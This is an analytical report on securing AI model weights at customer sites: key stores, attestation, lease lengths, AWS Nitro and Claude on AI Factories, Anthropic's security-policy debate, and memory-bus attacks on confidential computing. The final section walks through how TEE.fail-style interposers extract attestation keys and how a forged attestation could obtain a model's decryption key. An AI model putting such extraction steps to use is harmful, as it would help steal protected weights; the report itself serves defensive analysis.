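NVIDIA lets the parties to each deployment decide who owns the key store. It says that, to protect the model, the developer should control the policy for the model key, while the customer controls the infrastructure and its availability. A connected customer can use a store that Fortanix runs as an online service, so the customer does not control the machine it runs on. A disconnected customer needs the on-premises version. NVIDIA gives less guidance for the Kubernetes edition because it treats an external key store as the operator's configuration choice, outside the supported release.

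Fortanix describes its key store as a hardware security module (HSM), a separate device that keeps keys inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. In *How Can Enterprises Deploy Proprietary AI Models On-Premises Without Exposing Enterprise Data*, written for Fortanix, Jaiswal (2026) says that only the developer has custody of the keys and that no operator can override the release rules. Jaiswal also says the device meets Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard. At that level, an HSM must detect when someone opens its covers and erase its secrets.

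Storing the key in a hardware security module (HSM) is safer than storing it in a file. An administrator cannot copy the key from a disk or find it in a backup, and opening the device should destroy the key rather than expose it. The HSM also lets the developer keep a secret on site without relying on the security of the AI server.

But an HSM carries out commands from anyone with the right credentials, and releasing a key to an approved machine is one of its normal functions. The developer therefore has to know who holds the administrator credentials and where the verifier runs. According to NVIDIA, Fortanix's attestation and policy services can run on ordinary processors. If they ran on an unprotected server, a customer who controlled that server could change the verifier to approve every machine. The HSM would then release the key to any of them, even though nobody had tampered with the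 HSM itself.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the broker under the developer's control. To keep that control on a customer's premises, the developer would have to hold the administrator credentials itself, preferably split among several employees, and sign any change to the policy. The verifier would also have to run inside the HSM or a TEE. Jaiswal asserts that no override is possible, but this depends on arrangements like these, which the post does not describe.

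### Carrying certificates and revocations across the gap

The verifier also needs current information from the chipmakers. For a GPU, it needs reference values for the firmware and drivers, and it must check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates behind the GPU's signature. In terms last modified on 4 September 2026, NVIDIA describes an online service for each, plus a third that does the whole comparison and returns a signed pass or fail.

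Doing the comparison on site still requires a connection, because the local program relies on NVIDIA's cloud for reference values and certificate status, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*. For air-gapped systems, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends Trust Outpost, which caches both kinds of data. But Trust Outpost needs an account key to log in to NVIDIA's online services, as NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)* explains. Presumably, someone fills the cache on a connected machine and carries the data to the site.

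The manufacturer's signature stops a courier from altering this data unnoticed, but not from leaving the newest file behind. A customer who controls the cache can also keep supplying an old file. The only defence against either is a limit on how old the data may be.

The sample certificate-status response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is dated 05:56 on 11 September 2024, with the next update due exactly 24 hours later. The sample request omits a nonce, so the response is not tied to one query and a site can reuse it until it expires. A site that enforced this limit would need a new response delivered every day and could not restart its model without a current one. If it accepted month-old responses instead, it could keep working, but it could also release the key to a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA had revoked weeks earlier.

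Other data go stale more slowly:

| What someone must carry in | How it ages | What can happen with an old copy |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate status | The sample answer lasts 24 hours | The site cannot start the model, or it accepts a revoked GPU |
| Certificate of the service that signs those answers | The sample certificate ran for three years, until 31 October 2026 | The verifier rejects new answers signed with it |
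| Reference values | NVIDIA updates firmware or discovers a flaw in an old version | The verifier refuses the new firmware or accepts the flawed one |
| The developer's release policy | The developer approves or withdraws a version of its software | The key store releases the key to withdrawn software |

Intel and AMD issue certificates and revocations for their processors as well, so the courier has to bring those too.

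NVIDIA does not give a general maximum age for cached data. Its reference-value service sends no instructions on how long to keep a copy, according to *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, a wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body, so each client applies its own rule. In the feature request, the outside user asks NVIDIA to recommend a refresh interval and advise on who should control the cache, because whoever controls it can give the verifier an outdated revocation list.

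NVIDIA's terms partly address the problem of stale data. A company that caches the data as part of a product must publish how often it refreshes the cache, warn that NVIDIA may update more frequently, and pass on revocations promptly. But a site served by a monthly courier won't receive a revocation until the next visit, however promptly the company sends it. The developer has the most to lose from stale data, so it would do better to set a maximum age for the data in its release policy.

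The developer may also want to revoke its own key, for instance after a customer breaks the contract. NVIDIA's acceptance test for this case checks that disabling the key prevents the model from being decrypted at boot or start-up, but a server that has already loaded the model may not restart for months. NVIDIA lists attestation heartbeats among the signals that operators of the Fortanix version monitor, but does not say that a missed heartbeat stops the model.

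### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE's standard, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), also makes continued use conditional. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, on the standard's purpose: "WCM protects the model from the customer." OPAQUE released it in September 2026 as a preview for developers, with a software library and a public set of tests.

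Siddique explains the mechanism in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies a particular set of weights and includes a policy. The policy lists the accepted measurements of the software that may run the weights and the hardware evidence the machine must supply. The builder, usually the developer, and the custodian, which operates the key-release service, both sign the policy, so neither can change the conditions alone. The broker also stores the identity of the approved manifest in advance. Otherwise, an attacker could write a new manifest, sign it with two of their own keys and present it as valid.

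When a machine requests the model key, the broker sends a single-use challenge, which the machine must include in its attestation. WCM also uses the temporary key pair that Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose, so only the attested machine can open the broker's reply. This defeats a relay attack, in which an unapproved machine forwards an approved machine's attestation.

The manifest does not make a carelessly written program safe. Siddique notes that if the approved program contains a function for exporting the weights, attestation does not remove it.

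At a disconnected site, the custodian would probably be the customer or its contractor. The two signatures would still prevent the custodian from rewriting the policy, but the custodian also runs the broker that enforces it. A custodian able to modify the broker could remove the policy check without changing the manifest. WCM therefore needs a protected key store as much as NVIDIA's design does.

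OPAQUE's public tests cover signatures, key release, the handling of keys while a model runs, and models derived from other models. There are 91 cases at four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10), and the reference software passes all of them. But the tests use made-up certificates instead of chip manufacturers' certificates, and they do not cryptographically verify GPU evidence. In the public demonstration, the broker and the workload run in one ordinary Python program with a placeholder key. Siddique ran a similar example in which the broker released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. These results show that the rules work in software, but Siddique describes them as a self-test, not an independent certification.

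OPAQUE also says that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. These runs are better evidence that the protocol works with real chips, but only OPAQUE has reported them, and none of the runs it describes took place at a site without a network. The company also reports that two independent builds of its library gave identical output across 5,948 files. This helps a user confirm that the software matches its source code, but it does not test the hardware. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature cannot show whether an attacker has already extracted the signing key from the chip, and OPAQUE does not claim to have solved this problem.

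### How long a lease should last

Under WCM, a running model must renew its authorisation within a set period or stop answering requests and wipe the key. Google's connected servers follow a similar rule, with a 30-minute limit on missed heartbeats. The decrypted weights must also be cleared from memory. Siddique warns that a status change in a Python program does not prove that this has happened.

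If a customer renews a 30-day lease on 1 June and the developer revokes the authorisation on 4 June over a breach of contract, the machine will keep working for the remaining 27 days because no message from the developer reaches it. A network connection would not help much against a hostile customer, who could block the revocation.

With a 24-hour lease, the developer would wait at most a day. But if an honest customer loses contact with the developer for two days, the model stops within the first day and stays off at least until the end of the second. A bank that uses the model to screen payments would probably refuse such a contract.

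Both risks depend on the length of the lease. If a lease lasts for a time *L* and the customer renews it at regular intervals *r*, at least *L − r* remains when contact breaks off. The model can therefore keep running through any outage up to *L − r* long, but a customer whose access the developer has revoked can also keep using it for up to *L*.

| Lease | Renewal | Outage the model is sure to survive | Longest use after revocation |
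|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Every hour | 23 hours | 24 hours |
| 7 days | Every day | 6 days | 7 days |
| 30 days | Every week | 23 days | 30 days |

More frequent renewal narrows the gap between the last two columns, but the final column cannot fall below the one before it, because a dishonest customer can also use any period in which an honest customer can work without the developer.

An air-gapped site is never connected to the developer, so people have to carry the renewals. The machine could write a request containing a nonce and a fresh attestation, and a courier would take it to the developer. The developer would check the request, sign a renewal for that nonce and send the renewal back. Because each renewal needs a courier, a one-month lease is more realistic than a one-day lease.

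Letting the on-site broker renew the machines' leases by itself would be simpler, but the developer would have no part in the renewal, and a revocation would have no effect until someone delivered it to the broker. To keep any control, the developer would have to give the broker a lease of its own. Unless the developer extended that lease, the broker could no longer renew the machines' leases.

No lease, whatever its length, affects a copy of the weights that the customer has already extracted.

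### Clocks, old copies and counters

The virtual machine needs the current time to determine whether its lease has expired, and a virtual machine normally gets the time from the host. If the host reports 2 June every day, a lease that ends on 1 July never expires. Siddique tells those who deploy WCM to use "a suitable time source" but leaves the choice to them.

Recent processors solve part of this. Intel's TDX gives a confidential virtual machine a counter of processor ticks that the host's software cannot change, and AMD's Secure TSC does much the same. The virtual machine can record the counter when it receives a 30-day lease and stop after 30 days' worth of ticks, whatever date the host reports. The counter keeps running while the virtual machine is paused, so the host cannot extend the lease by pausing it.

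The counter measures only the time since the server last started, so after a restart the virtual machine cannot use it to determine how long it was off. The safest response is never to save the model key to disk, so that a restart erases the key and the virtual machine has to request it from the broker again.

This passes the problem to the broker, which must know the date to judge whether a lease or a certificate is still valid. At a connected site, it can ask an outside time server for a signed answer that includes a fresh nonce. The host can delay that answer but cannot forge it or replay an old one. A disconnected broker needs its own clock, such as a battery-powered one that sits inside an HSM and that only the developer can set. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by about a minute a month, which hardly matters for a 30-day lease. A satellite receiver is a poor substitute because the customer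 controls the antenna and could feed it a false signal.

The host can also restore an old copy of the broker's records. Suppose a courier delivers a revocation on Monday and the broker writes it to its disk. That evening, the customer replaces the disk's contents with Sunday's backup. The broker starts up with no record of the revocation and releases the key again. Encrypting the disk or signing the records does not prevent this, because the backup is a genuine copy of what the broker wrote. Restoring a backup can also bring back an old manifest that accepted a program the developer has since withdrawn.

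A monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can only go up, exposes the substitution. Each time the broker changes its records, it raises the counter and writes the new value into the records. If Monday's revocation raised the counter from 41 to 42, the restored backup still contains 41. The broker detects the mismatch with the hardware counter and refuses to release any keys. The counter has to be in a device that the customer cannot reset or replace, such as the developer's HSM, because restoring the backup could also return a counter simulated by the host's software to 41.

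The developer needs the clock as well as the counter. If the customer never lets the courier in on Monday, the records and the counter both stay at 41, and only the end of the lease stops the model. A developer could depend less on the clock by leasing an amount of use, say a billion tokens, and having the protected software count the tokens used. Slowing the clock would then not help the customer, but the running total would need the same protection against being replaced with an old backup.

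This protection also stops honest customers from restoring a backup on their own. If the broker's disk fails, the counter will reject last night's backup just as it would reject an attack. The developer then has to approve the restoration, and at an air-gapped site that means waiting for a courier while the model is down.

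## Claude on Amazon's machines, in its cloud and in customers' buildings

When Claude runs on Amazon's machines in a customer's building, the machines stay connected to Amazon's cloud and Amazon's staff run them, which avoids most of the problems of a disconnected site. But Anthropic then has to trust Amazon, which designs much of the hardware and operates the software that runs the model. In its own data centres, Amazon also has physical possession of the machines.

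### The December 2026 launch

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), introduced AI Factories. The customer provides a data centre and electricity, and AWS installs and runs the chips, network and storage (AWS, 2025). AWS says installation takes about three to six months once the data centre is ready.

Claude joined Amazon's AI Factories service on 2 December 2026. Amazon announced in *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) that customers could use Claude through Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, with all computation done in their own buildings. They can choose Claude Opus, Sonnet or Haiku. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, reported that Fable, the line above Opus, is available only in a limited number of regions. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*,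 writes that access to Fable depends on the country. Neither lists the places or gives a reason. Even without Fable, Anthropic is taking a larger risk than Google, whose documentation for connected servers lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Amazon named three interested organisations: the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian legal software company Forlex, and Brazil's state-controlled energy company Petrobras. Wheatley describes Akbank as already using the system, but KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* points out that Amazon says only that the three are "looking to bring Claude on-premises". Given how long installation takes, Claude's weights may not be in any of their buildings yet.

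AWS's product page advertises OpenAI's models alongside Claude as part of the same offer, with inference "entirely within your own data center". Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) adds that the choice of models varies by geography. Neither source says which OpenAI models are available. OpenAI (2026) opened its announcement from the same conference with other news, including cybersecurity models on Bedrock, so most of the public detail about the on-site service concerns Claude.

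Cornelißen quotes The Register's view that customers find this more attractive than a pledge not to keep their data, which is "a promise rather than a technical barrier". Сизов (2026) notes in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* that this also lets Anthropic reach organisations that would otherwise have had to use open-weight models.

### Who can reach the machines

The customer hosts the infrastructure, and AWS runs it. AWS says only its own staff may operate it, and a customer can require that the local staff have a particular nationality or security clearance. But the customer controls who enters the building, or a landlord does if AWS installs the machines in space the customer leases from a data-centre company. Several organisations, such as government agencies, can also share one AI Factory. Quite a few people who work for neither Anthropic nor AWS may therefore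 be able to get near the weights.

Anthropic may have little direct control over these people. One of the selling points of AI Factories is that customers don't have to negotiate a separate agreement with each model's developer. Anthropic depends on AWS to keep the customer away from the weights. Anthropic also cannot see the prompts, so it depends on AWS to notice misuse.

The machines remain connected to an AWS region, one of the groups of data centres that make up AWS's public cloud. Customers manage their AI Factory through that region's usual console, while prompts and answers stay in the building unless the customer connects the model to an outside service. The connection is an advantage for protecting the weights because a key broker outside the building could check the machines each time they start, without couriers or an on-site key store.

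AWS has not said whether it works this way. Its published answers to customers' questions also don't cover what happens to a loaded model if the customer cuts the connection, whereas Google's connected servers shut the model down after half an hour without one. Cornelißen found no description from AWS or Anthropic of an AI Factory working without any network.

### The requirements Anthropic set

Amazon says that AWS "meets the security requirements set by Anthropic". Neither Amazon nor the press accounts of the launch specify those requirements. According to Сизов, Amazon cites its new Nitro v7 hardware as one reason Anthropic allowed Claude on customers' premises for the first time. Isolation from the operator was therefore probably one of the requirements. AWS also says it works with the developers of closed models to validate those models for AI Factories, so Anthropic presumably had a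 chance to inspect the arrangement before agreeing.

A developer with Anthropic's published views would want to know who controls the key that decrypts the weights, which software can receive that key, and what happens when someone opens a server. None of the companies has publicly answered these questions. Cornelißen looked for information about the weights and found nothing on who owns or holds them.

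There are good reasons to keep some details secret, such as the layout of an alarm system. But in 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a general design for protecting weights, and NVIDIA has published its procedure for releasing keys, so a description at that level of detail would probably reveal few secrets.

### How Nitro keeps operators out

On an ordinary cloud server, the management software runs on the same processor as the customers' programs, and an administrator who logs in to it can often read those programs' memory. AWS designed its Nitro system to remove this access.

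Nitro moves most of the work of managing a server onto separate cards with their own processors. The cards handle the network, the storage and its encryption, and the commands that start and stop virtual machines. A security chip on the main circuit board keeps software on the main processor from altering the server's firmware. The only management software left on the main processor is a small hypervisor with no login, which divides the server into virtual machines and keeps them apart.

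AWS says its staff and systems have no mechanism for logging in to a Nitro server, reading a virtual machine's memory, or reading customer data on encrypted drives. It calls this "zero operator access". Staff control the server from outside with a fixed set of commands, none of which reads a customer's memory.

Nitro protects well against a curious or bribed administrator, who would find no command that gives them access. But its hypervisor is part of that protection, so anyone relying on Nitro has to trust it, whereas Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines are shielded from the hypervisor too.

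The signatures also differ. The signature on an Intel machine's attestation traces back to Intel, which has no obvious interest in helping a cloud company steal a model. Nitro can also produce attestations, but AWS signs them, so a developer that checks one has only AWS's word about a machine AWS built. That helps against a thief inside AWS who lacks the signing key, but not against AWS itself.

AWS advertises that Nitro installs firmware updates and bug fixes while the server keeps running. Any large system needs this, since known flaws would otherwise stay open for longer. But it also means that, while a server has the weights in memory, AWS can change the software that keeps AWS out. AWS promises that no mechanism for access exists, so it would have to build one before it could get in. A court could order AWS to do that, or a determined management could decide to.

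### Trainium, NVIDIA GPUs and outside review

Claude can run in an AI Factory on NVIDIA's GPUs or on Trainium, the AI chip Amazon designs. Amazon says Nitro v7 provides zero operator access for both. The protection comes from the server around the chip. No operator can log in to the server, so none can use it to read the chip's memory.

With GPUs, a developer could in principle ask for NVIDIA's confidential mode as a second safeguard, since AWS could not forge the GPU's signed report by changing AWS firmware. Amazon attributes the protection to Nitro, whose guarantees do not depend on that mode. Amazon designs both the Trainium accelerator and the system that protects it, so no independent chip maker vouches for the accelerator.

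It is unclear what the seventh version adds. By June 2026, AWS already described AI Factories as designed with no operator access. In *Enabling AI sovereignty on AWS*, AWS makes the same promise for all its modern servers, including those with Trainium chips. The new version may close gaps in how Nitro handles accelerators, or it may mostly be faster.

The main outside check is a review by NCC Group, a British security firm, which according to AWS "validated the design of the Nitro System". The review has some value because NCC Group examined whether the design gave operators a way in. But it dates from 2023, so it cannot have covered v7, and a sound design does not prove that a particular server in Istanbul runs the firmware that the design specifies. Cornelißen calls zero operator access a promise by AWS and found no independent check of it. This criticism is too harsh on the older system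 but seems fair for the new one.

AWS has also written its commitments about Nitro into its service terms. If AWS broke them by reading a customer's data, the customer would have a claim for breach of contract, but would have to discover the breach to bring it.

### Whose secrets the promise covers

Amazon promised in its launch statement to protect prompts and completions. Developers don't have access to customers' content, and neither they nor AWS may train on it. AWS goes a little further on its product page, saying that "no one, including AWS" can access the customer's sensitive workloads. These promises all concern the customer's data, and none mentions the model's weights.

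The same mechanism would partly protect the weights. They sit in the same memory as the prompts while the model runs, so an administrator who can't read the prompts can't read the weights either. A prompt arrives encrypted from the customer and disappears when the model has answered, but someone has to deliver the weights to AWS, store them, send copies to each site, decrypt them and replace them when a new version comes out. Amazon says that Bedrock supports zero operator access "during inference", which doesn't cover those other steps.

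AWS already lets customers keep their encryption keys in a key manager outside its cloud. If Anthropic kept the keys to Claude's weights this way, AWS could not decrypt its stored copies without asking Anthropic. But the weights would still have to reach a running machine in readable form, and the software on that machine is part of AWS's service.

That last point depends on how a customer buys Claude, because Anthropic also sells a service called Claude Platform on AWS. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS operates the inference stack (the software that loads the model and answers requests) on Bedrock, while Anthropic operates it on Claude Platform and AWS handles the login and the bill.

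| | Claude Platform on AWS | Bedrock in AWS's cloud | Bedrock in an AI Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | AWS, for newer accounts | AWS | Customer |
| Who runs the inference stack | Anthropic | AWS | AWS |
| Who processes the prompts | Anthropic | AWS | AWS |
| When new models arrive | Usually the day Anthropic releases them | On Bedrock's schedule | After they reach AWS's regions |

In June 2026, AWS warned that requests to Claude Platform might go to Anthropic's primary cloud and that data might not stay with AWS. Anthropic now says that it uses AWS's infrastructure, but that it might still process requests outside AWS if they come from workspaces created before 18 September 2026.

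Bedrock is the better choice for a bank that wants to keep its prompts from Anthropic, and Anthropic recommends it to customers who need AWS to be the only company processing their data. Claude Platform is the better choice for protecting the weights. There, Anthropic is AWS's customer, so the weights are customer data and should get the full protection AWS promises with Nitro. Anthropic chooses the program that reads them, and AWS's staff have no login to the server underneath. On Bedrock, AWS is in effect its own customer. Nitro shields the virtual machine from the people who run the server, but another part of AWS decides what runs inside it.

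Claude comes closest to the customer in an AI Factory, which uses the Bedrock arrangement. Anthropic therefore doesn't operate the software around its own weights there.

### If Amazon were the thief

Senior managers at Amazon could have a motive to copy Claude, because the company develops its own models, including the Nova family and an open model called Ergo. Cornelißen reports that Amazon released Ergo in the same week as the Claude launch.

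The simplest way for AWS to copy the weights would be to add a function to the Bedrock software that writes them out. Nitro would protect the altered software from other AWS staff just as it did the original. AWS could also send the servers a firmware update that lets an operator read memory. In its own data centres, its technicians could take a server apart with as much time and equipment as they needed and no outside observers.

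Anthropic could block the first method by approving each version of the serving program and running the key broker itself. But AWS signs Nitro's attestations, so it could sign a false one for the altered program. Preventing that would require attestations from a chip maker that Amazon doesn't control, such as Intel, which Google lets its cloud customers use as the verifier. There is no public information on whether Anthropic has any of these safeguards for Claude on Bedrock.

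The remaining protection is commercial, and it is considerable. Stealing the model would require many engineers to take part or ignore it, and any of them could disclose it. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so the theft would damage its own holding. If the theft became public, other companies would wonder what else AWS had copied from its servers. AWS has a lot to lose because its business depends on the claim that it can't see customers' data. Amazon also has less reason to steal the model because it already earns money from selling access to Claude and may have contractual rights that make theft unnecessary.

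These reasons restrain Amazon as a company better than they restrain a small group within it. A few well-placed engineers working for a foreign government would not be deterred by the risk to Amazon's share price. Nitro makes their work harder by removing ordinary administrators' access. This concentrates the danger in the teams that write the firmware and the Bedrock software, and a foreign government would have reason to infiltrate those teams even if AWS itself were not malicious.

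Governments can also apply pressure openly. Cornelißen notes that Amazon and Anthropic are both subject to US law, including the CLOUD Act, which can require American companies to hand over data they control abroad. In their announcements, neither company addresses the legal question of whether such an order covers data that AWS says it has no means of reading.

### Did Anthropic's safety policy promise more?

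A public argument about this danger began a year before the launch, over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more dangerous. One set, ASL-3, is meant for models that could seriously help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under its security requirements, Anthropic must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

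In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a November 2025 post on LessWrong, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. He pointed out that the policy's list of attackers included "corporate espionage teams". Google, Microsoft and Amazon could all assemble such a team, and Claude ran on machines in their data centres. Habryka reasoned that if their executives wanted the weights, they could send people to the machines and take them. He thought most people in the field would agree that current technology couldn't prevent this, though he allowed that Anthropic might have negotiated special protections that other cloud customers don't get.

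A commenter replying on Anthropic's behalf denied any breach. The commenter wrote that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, that "cloud environments are no different", and that it had made no exceptions for the deployments Habryka named. The commenter added that they could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka then asked whether Anthropic was confident that none of its cloud providers could extract the weights, even with the support of senior executives.

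Another reply from Anthropic's side was that the threat Habryka described was outside the policy's scope. Anthropic had promised in the policy to deal with basic insider risk, but a May 2025 update excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request access for a limited time. On this reading, Anthropic never promised to stop a data-centre manager at Amazon, because such a manager is a sophisticated insider.

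Habryka objected that "insider" ordinarily means an employee of Anthropic, or at most a contractor. Extending it to the staff of other companies would exclude hundreds of people with a motive and an opportunity from the policy, which few readers would expect. The policy also addressed third-party environments separately, requiring Anthropic to document how its models would meet the security criteria even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. That requirement would be odd if everybody with access to the partner's machines were already excluded.

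The two replies from Anthropic's side can both be true, since Anthropic may apply the same standard everywhere while that standard leaves out people who already have access to the machines. But a reader who saw only the first reply would be more reassured than the second justifies. Habryka has the better case on the wording, because "corporate espionage teams" most naturally describes a rival company's spies, even when the rival owns the building. He had less evidence on the facts, since he inferred the weakness from what cloud companies usually sell, and Anthropic would not describe what it had bought.

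Anthropic has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Some of the old unilateral commitments are now only recommendations, which Anthropic says it will "strive to advance". Anthropic still firmly commits to at least ASL-3 protection, including its security controls, for models that reach the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. If that protection still covers partners' machines, as Anthropic's side said it did in 2025, the disagreement over who counts as an insider remains unresolved.

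AI Factories make the broad reading of "insider" harder to defend. A technician in Akbank's data centre works for neither Anthropic nor AWS, but may be able to walk up to a server that holds Claude. If that access made the technician an insider, Anthropic's commitment would exclude more people with every new customer. Otherwise, Anthropic has to protect the weights from a customer's espionage team inside the customer's building. Zero operator access is not enough in that case, because the technician can physically open the server without a login.

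## What someone holding the machine can do: TEE.fail and other memory-bus attacks

A server's memory modules sit in sockets next to the processor, and data travel between the two along wires called the memory bus. Confidential computing encrypts that traffic. Since 2025, university researchers have shown that someone who fits an interposer between a module and its socket can still extract the machine's attestation key, for under $1,000. With that key, an ordinary computer can pass as a protected one and request the key that decrypts the model's weights.

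### Why the encryption leaks

The memory encryption in Intel's and AMD's server processors is deterministic. As long as the encryption key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext, as Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains. Intel encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes. In simplified form, a block of data *P* at address *a* becomes

*C* = *E*(*P* ⊕ *T*(*a*)) ⊕ *T*(*a*)

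where *E* is encryption with a secret key, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and *T*(*a*) is a secret value that depends on the address. Thanks to *T*(*a*), the same data look different at two different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes with time, so if the same data return to the same address, the same ciphertext appears on the bus.

Suppose a program stores a yes-or-no answer at one memory address and rewrites it every second. An observer sees only two different ciphertexts and can tell when the answer changes. If the observer learns the answer once, perhaps by supplying the input, they can read every later answer without breaking the cipher. Intel (2026) calls this a dictionary attack and acknowledges that its encryption keeps data confidential only from someone who sees the ciphertext once, as in a cold-boot attack.

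This method would not work well on the model's weights, because the observer would have almost nothing to match. At two bytes per weight, each block holds eight weights, and the weights don't change while the model runs.

Signing keys are much more exposed. To sign an attestation, the processor multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret random number *k*. Software usually speeds this up by preparing a table of multiples of the point, then fetching one entry for each group of a few bits in *k*. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recovered *k* one group at a time by matching the ciphertext of each fetched entry to the ciphertexts of the table.

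They needed to observe only one signature. It consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, and the second satisfies

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*

where *h* is the fingerprint of the signed message, *d* is the private key and *n* is a published constant. Anyone who knows *k* can solve this for the private key: *d* = (*sk* − *h*)/*r* mod *n*.

### From WireTap to DDRop

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap on 30 September 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, they used second-hand electronics to build a passive interposer, a device that reads memory traffic without altering it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that obtaining a signing key takes under 45 minutes. The researchers used a forged attestation to join a test version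 of Secret Network, a blockchain that computes on private data, and received the secret its nodes work from.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and others, is an active attack that uses an interposer costing less than 50 euros. The interposer makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through the unprotected address. Intel and AMD had already released software fixes for BadRAM, an earlier attack of this kind. Intel's firmware, for instance, checks for duplicate addresses before it turns on confidential computing. Battering RAM gets past such checks by creating the duplicate later, while the server is running.

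Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4 memory. Newer servers, including Intel's TDX machines, use DDR5, which is faster and harder to tap. TEE.fail, published on 28 October 2025, showed that DDR5 servers can be attacked too. Chuang and colleagues attacked fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors using tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated measuring equipment. Earlier work had estimated that such a set-up would cost around $170,000.

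The attack still took considerable skill. A TDX server has at least 16 memory channels and the interposer could observe only one, so the team had to work out which addresses used that channel. They then modified the server's operating system to place the target data at those addresses, force it out of the processor's internal cache and pause the protected program at the right moments. An attacker therefore needs control of the host's system software as well as access to its memory sockets. According to the Ritual engineer, extraction takes about 15 minutes once everything is ready.

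Intel's attestation software works in main memory, so the team could extract the key that Intel certifies for each processor, even though Intel rated the machine fully up to date. On AMD's machines, they instead extracted signing keys that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's feature for hiding ciphertext from the host's software did not prevent this, because an interposer reads the ciphertext directly from the memory bus.

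In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed an attack that does not need the bulky measuring equipment. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. The new device is a small board that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. It stops selected writes from reaching memory, so the processor later reads old data. These data still decrypt correctly, so the processor cannot tell that they are out of date. On Intel's TDX, the team used this to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestations. The attacker also needs control of the server (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

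| Attack | Disclosed | Memory and processors | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4, Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4, Intel and AMD | Under €50 | Data from protected memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5, Intel and AMD | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5, Intel and AMD | Low-cost board | Forged Intel attestations and interference with AMD virtual machines |

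### From a stolen attestation key to the weights

An engineer at the bank who wants a copy of the model needs only the model key, because the encrypted weights are already on the bank's drives. The engineer doesn't need to read the GPU's memory.

The engineer extracts the attestation key from an up-to-date Intel server and writes a false attestation on an ordinary computer. The attestation contains the approved software fingerprints, which the engineer can copy from a genuine attestation, along with the broker's nonce and a public key the engineer has just generated. The signature is valid and traces back to Intel, so the broker encrypts the model key with the engineer's public key and sends it. The engineer decrypts the model key and uses it to decrypt the weights.

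The broker may also require a report from an NVIDIA GPU, but TEE.fail defeated that check too, without breaking NVIDIA's chip. Chuang and colleagues presented the attestation of a genuine GPU in a different computer as their own, and ran their programs without any protection. A GPU's signed report describes only the GPU itself, so the broker relies on the confidential virtual machine to confirm that the GPU is attached to it. If the virtual machine's attestation is forged, the broker can't trust that confirmation.

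Blackwell GPUs, like Hopper GPUs, leave their memory unencrypted because encrypting it would slow every calculation too much, according to *CloakLM* (2026). Access restrictions protect the memory instead. But the model key reaches the CPU first, and an attacker who gets it there doesn't have to get past those restrictions.

Someone who holds the approved server can also attack it without forging an attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted the private key that a running Secret Network program used to agree on shared secrets with other machines, and they did so without using the machine's attestation key. A confidential virtual machine similarly uses a temporary private key to decrypt the broker's reply, so an interposer on the approved server could probably expose that key too. The attestation would still be accurate, because the approved software really would be running on the approved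 machine.

### What a release policy can still stop

The broker's rules therefore have to deal with both an attacker who uses a key stolen from another machine and one who tampers with the server the developer approved.

| What the broker requires | Key stolen from another machine | Tampering with the approved server |
|---|---|---|
| Any genuine chip running approved software | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
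| Current firmware | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| A fresh nonce and a temporary key pair | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| A report from a genuine GPU | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| A processor on a list of registered chips | Stops it | Does not stop it |
| The owner's signature for the processor | Stops it if the owner guards its machines | Does not stop it if the owner is the attacker |

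A list of registered chips works because each processor has its own key and identifier. Intel's certificate for the key includes the identifier, so, as Sakurai notes, an attacker who steals an attestation key can forge everything in an attestation except which chip signed it. If the developer has registered only the bank's own server, an attestation signed with a key from a second-hand server will be rejected.

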